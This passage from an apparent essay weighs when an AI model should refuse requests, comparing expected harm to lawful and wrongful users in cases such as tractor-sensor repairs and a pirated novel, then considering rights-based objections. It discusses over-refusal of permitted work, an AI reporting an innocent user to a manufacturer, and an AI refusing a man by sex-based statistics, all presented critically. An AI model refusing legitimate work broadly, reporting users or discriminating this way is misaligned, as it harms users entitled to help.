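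The calculation also clarifies the argument that users can get help elsewhere. If 70 per cent of wrongful users find another source, refusal prevents only 30 per cent of the harm. But lawful users can look elsewhere too, and the table's figures apply only if they find nothing. If they succeed equally often, the loss from refusing repairs falls from $190,000 to $57,000, and the loss from refusing the novel falls from $500 to $150. The better policy stays the same in both cases. Availability changes the decision only when one group is better at finding alternatives. A pirate may well be more persistent than a farmer in the middle of a harvest, which would weaken the case for refusal.

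An assistant can often do better by refusing some requests than by granting or refusing them all. Suppose all 50 wrongful repair requests are among 60 requests to disable exhaust controls. If the assistant refuses only those 60, it still prevents $7,500 of harm but costs the 10 lawful users only $2,000. It gains far more from distinguishing exhaust systems from sensors than from becoming stricter about all repairs.

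*p* is the hardest figure to obtain because users don't say when their requests are wrongful. A provider that counted only its own legal risk would refuse all 1,000 repairs, so it also has to count its users' losses.

### Rights that resist addition

Many philosophers would object to the whole calculation. John Rawls criticised utilitarianism for treating gains and losses to different people as if they all belonged to one person. Suppose a million people would each get a dollar's worth of amusement from an actor's stolen private photographs. The total might exceed any sum that would compensate the actor, but an assistant still shouldn't help spread the photographs, because if the actor has a right to privacy, it holds no matter how many people would enjoy seeing them.

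This objection is correct about serious rights, and the calculation should not decide cases that involve them. Copyright is a less clear example. The US Constitution lets Congress grant it for limited times "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", so the public's benefit is part of its justification. European law gives more weight to an author's personal connection with the work. On either view, an author can fairly object to an assistant that hands out a whole new novel, whatever the result of the calculation. The manufacturer's interest in deciding who replaces a sensor is much harder to describe as such a right.

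Users have rights too, though seldom a right to a particular assistant's help. A refusal that wastes some of an innocent farmer's time is usually acceptable if it prevents enough harm to others. Reporting that farmer to the manufacturer because most people who asked the same question were guilty would not be acceptable. The farmer would be punished for what other people did, with no chance to respond. The calculation can help a provider decide when its assistant should decline, but it can't justify enforcement.

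It can also lead to discrimination. Lawfare describes an AI that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women and therefore refuses a man something it would do for a woman. The man would have a fair complaint, because he would be refused for what other men had done, even if the statistics were accurate and a separate value of *p* for each sex reduced the total number of mistakes. A provider can avoid this by estimating *p* from what users ask for, such as help disabling an exhaust system, and not from who they are.
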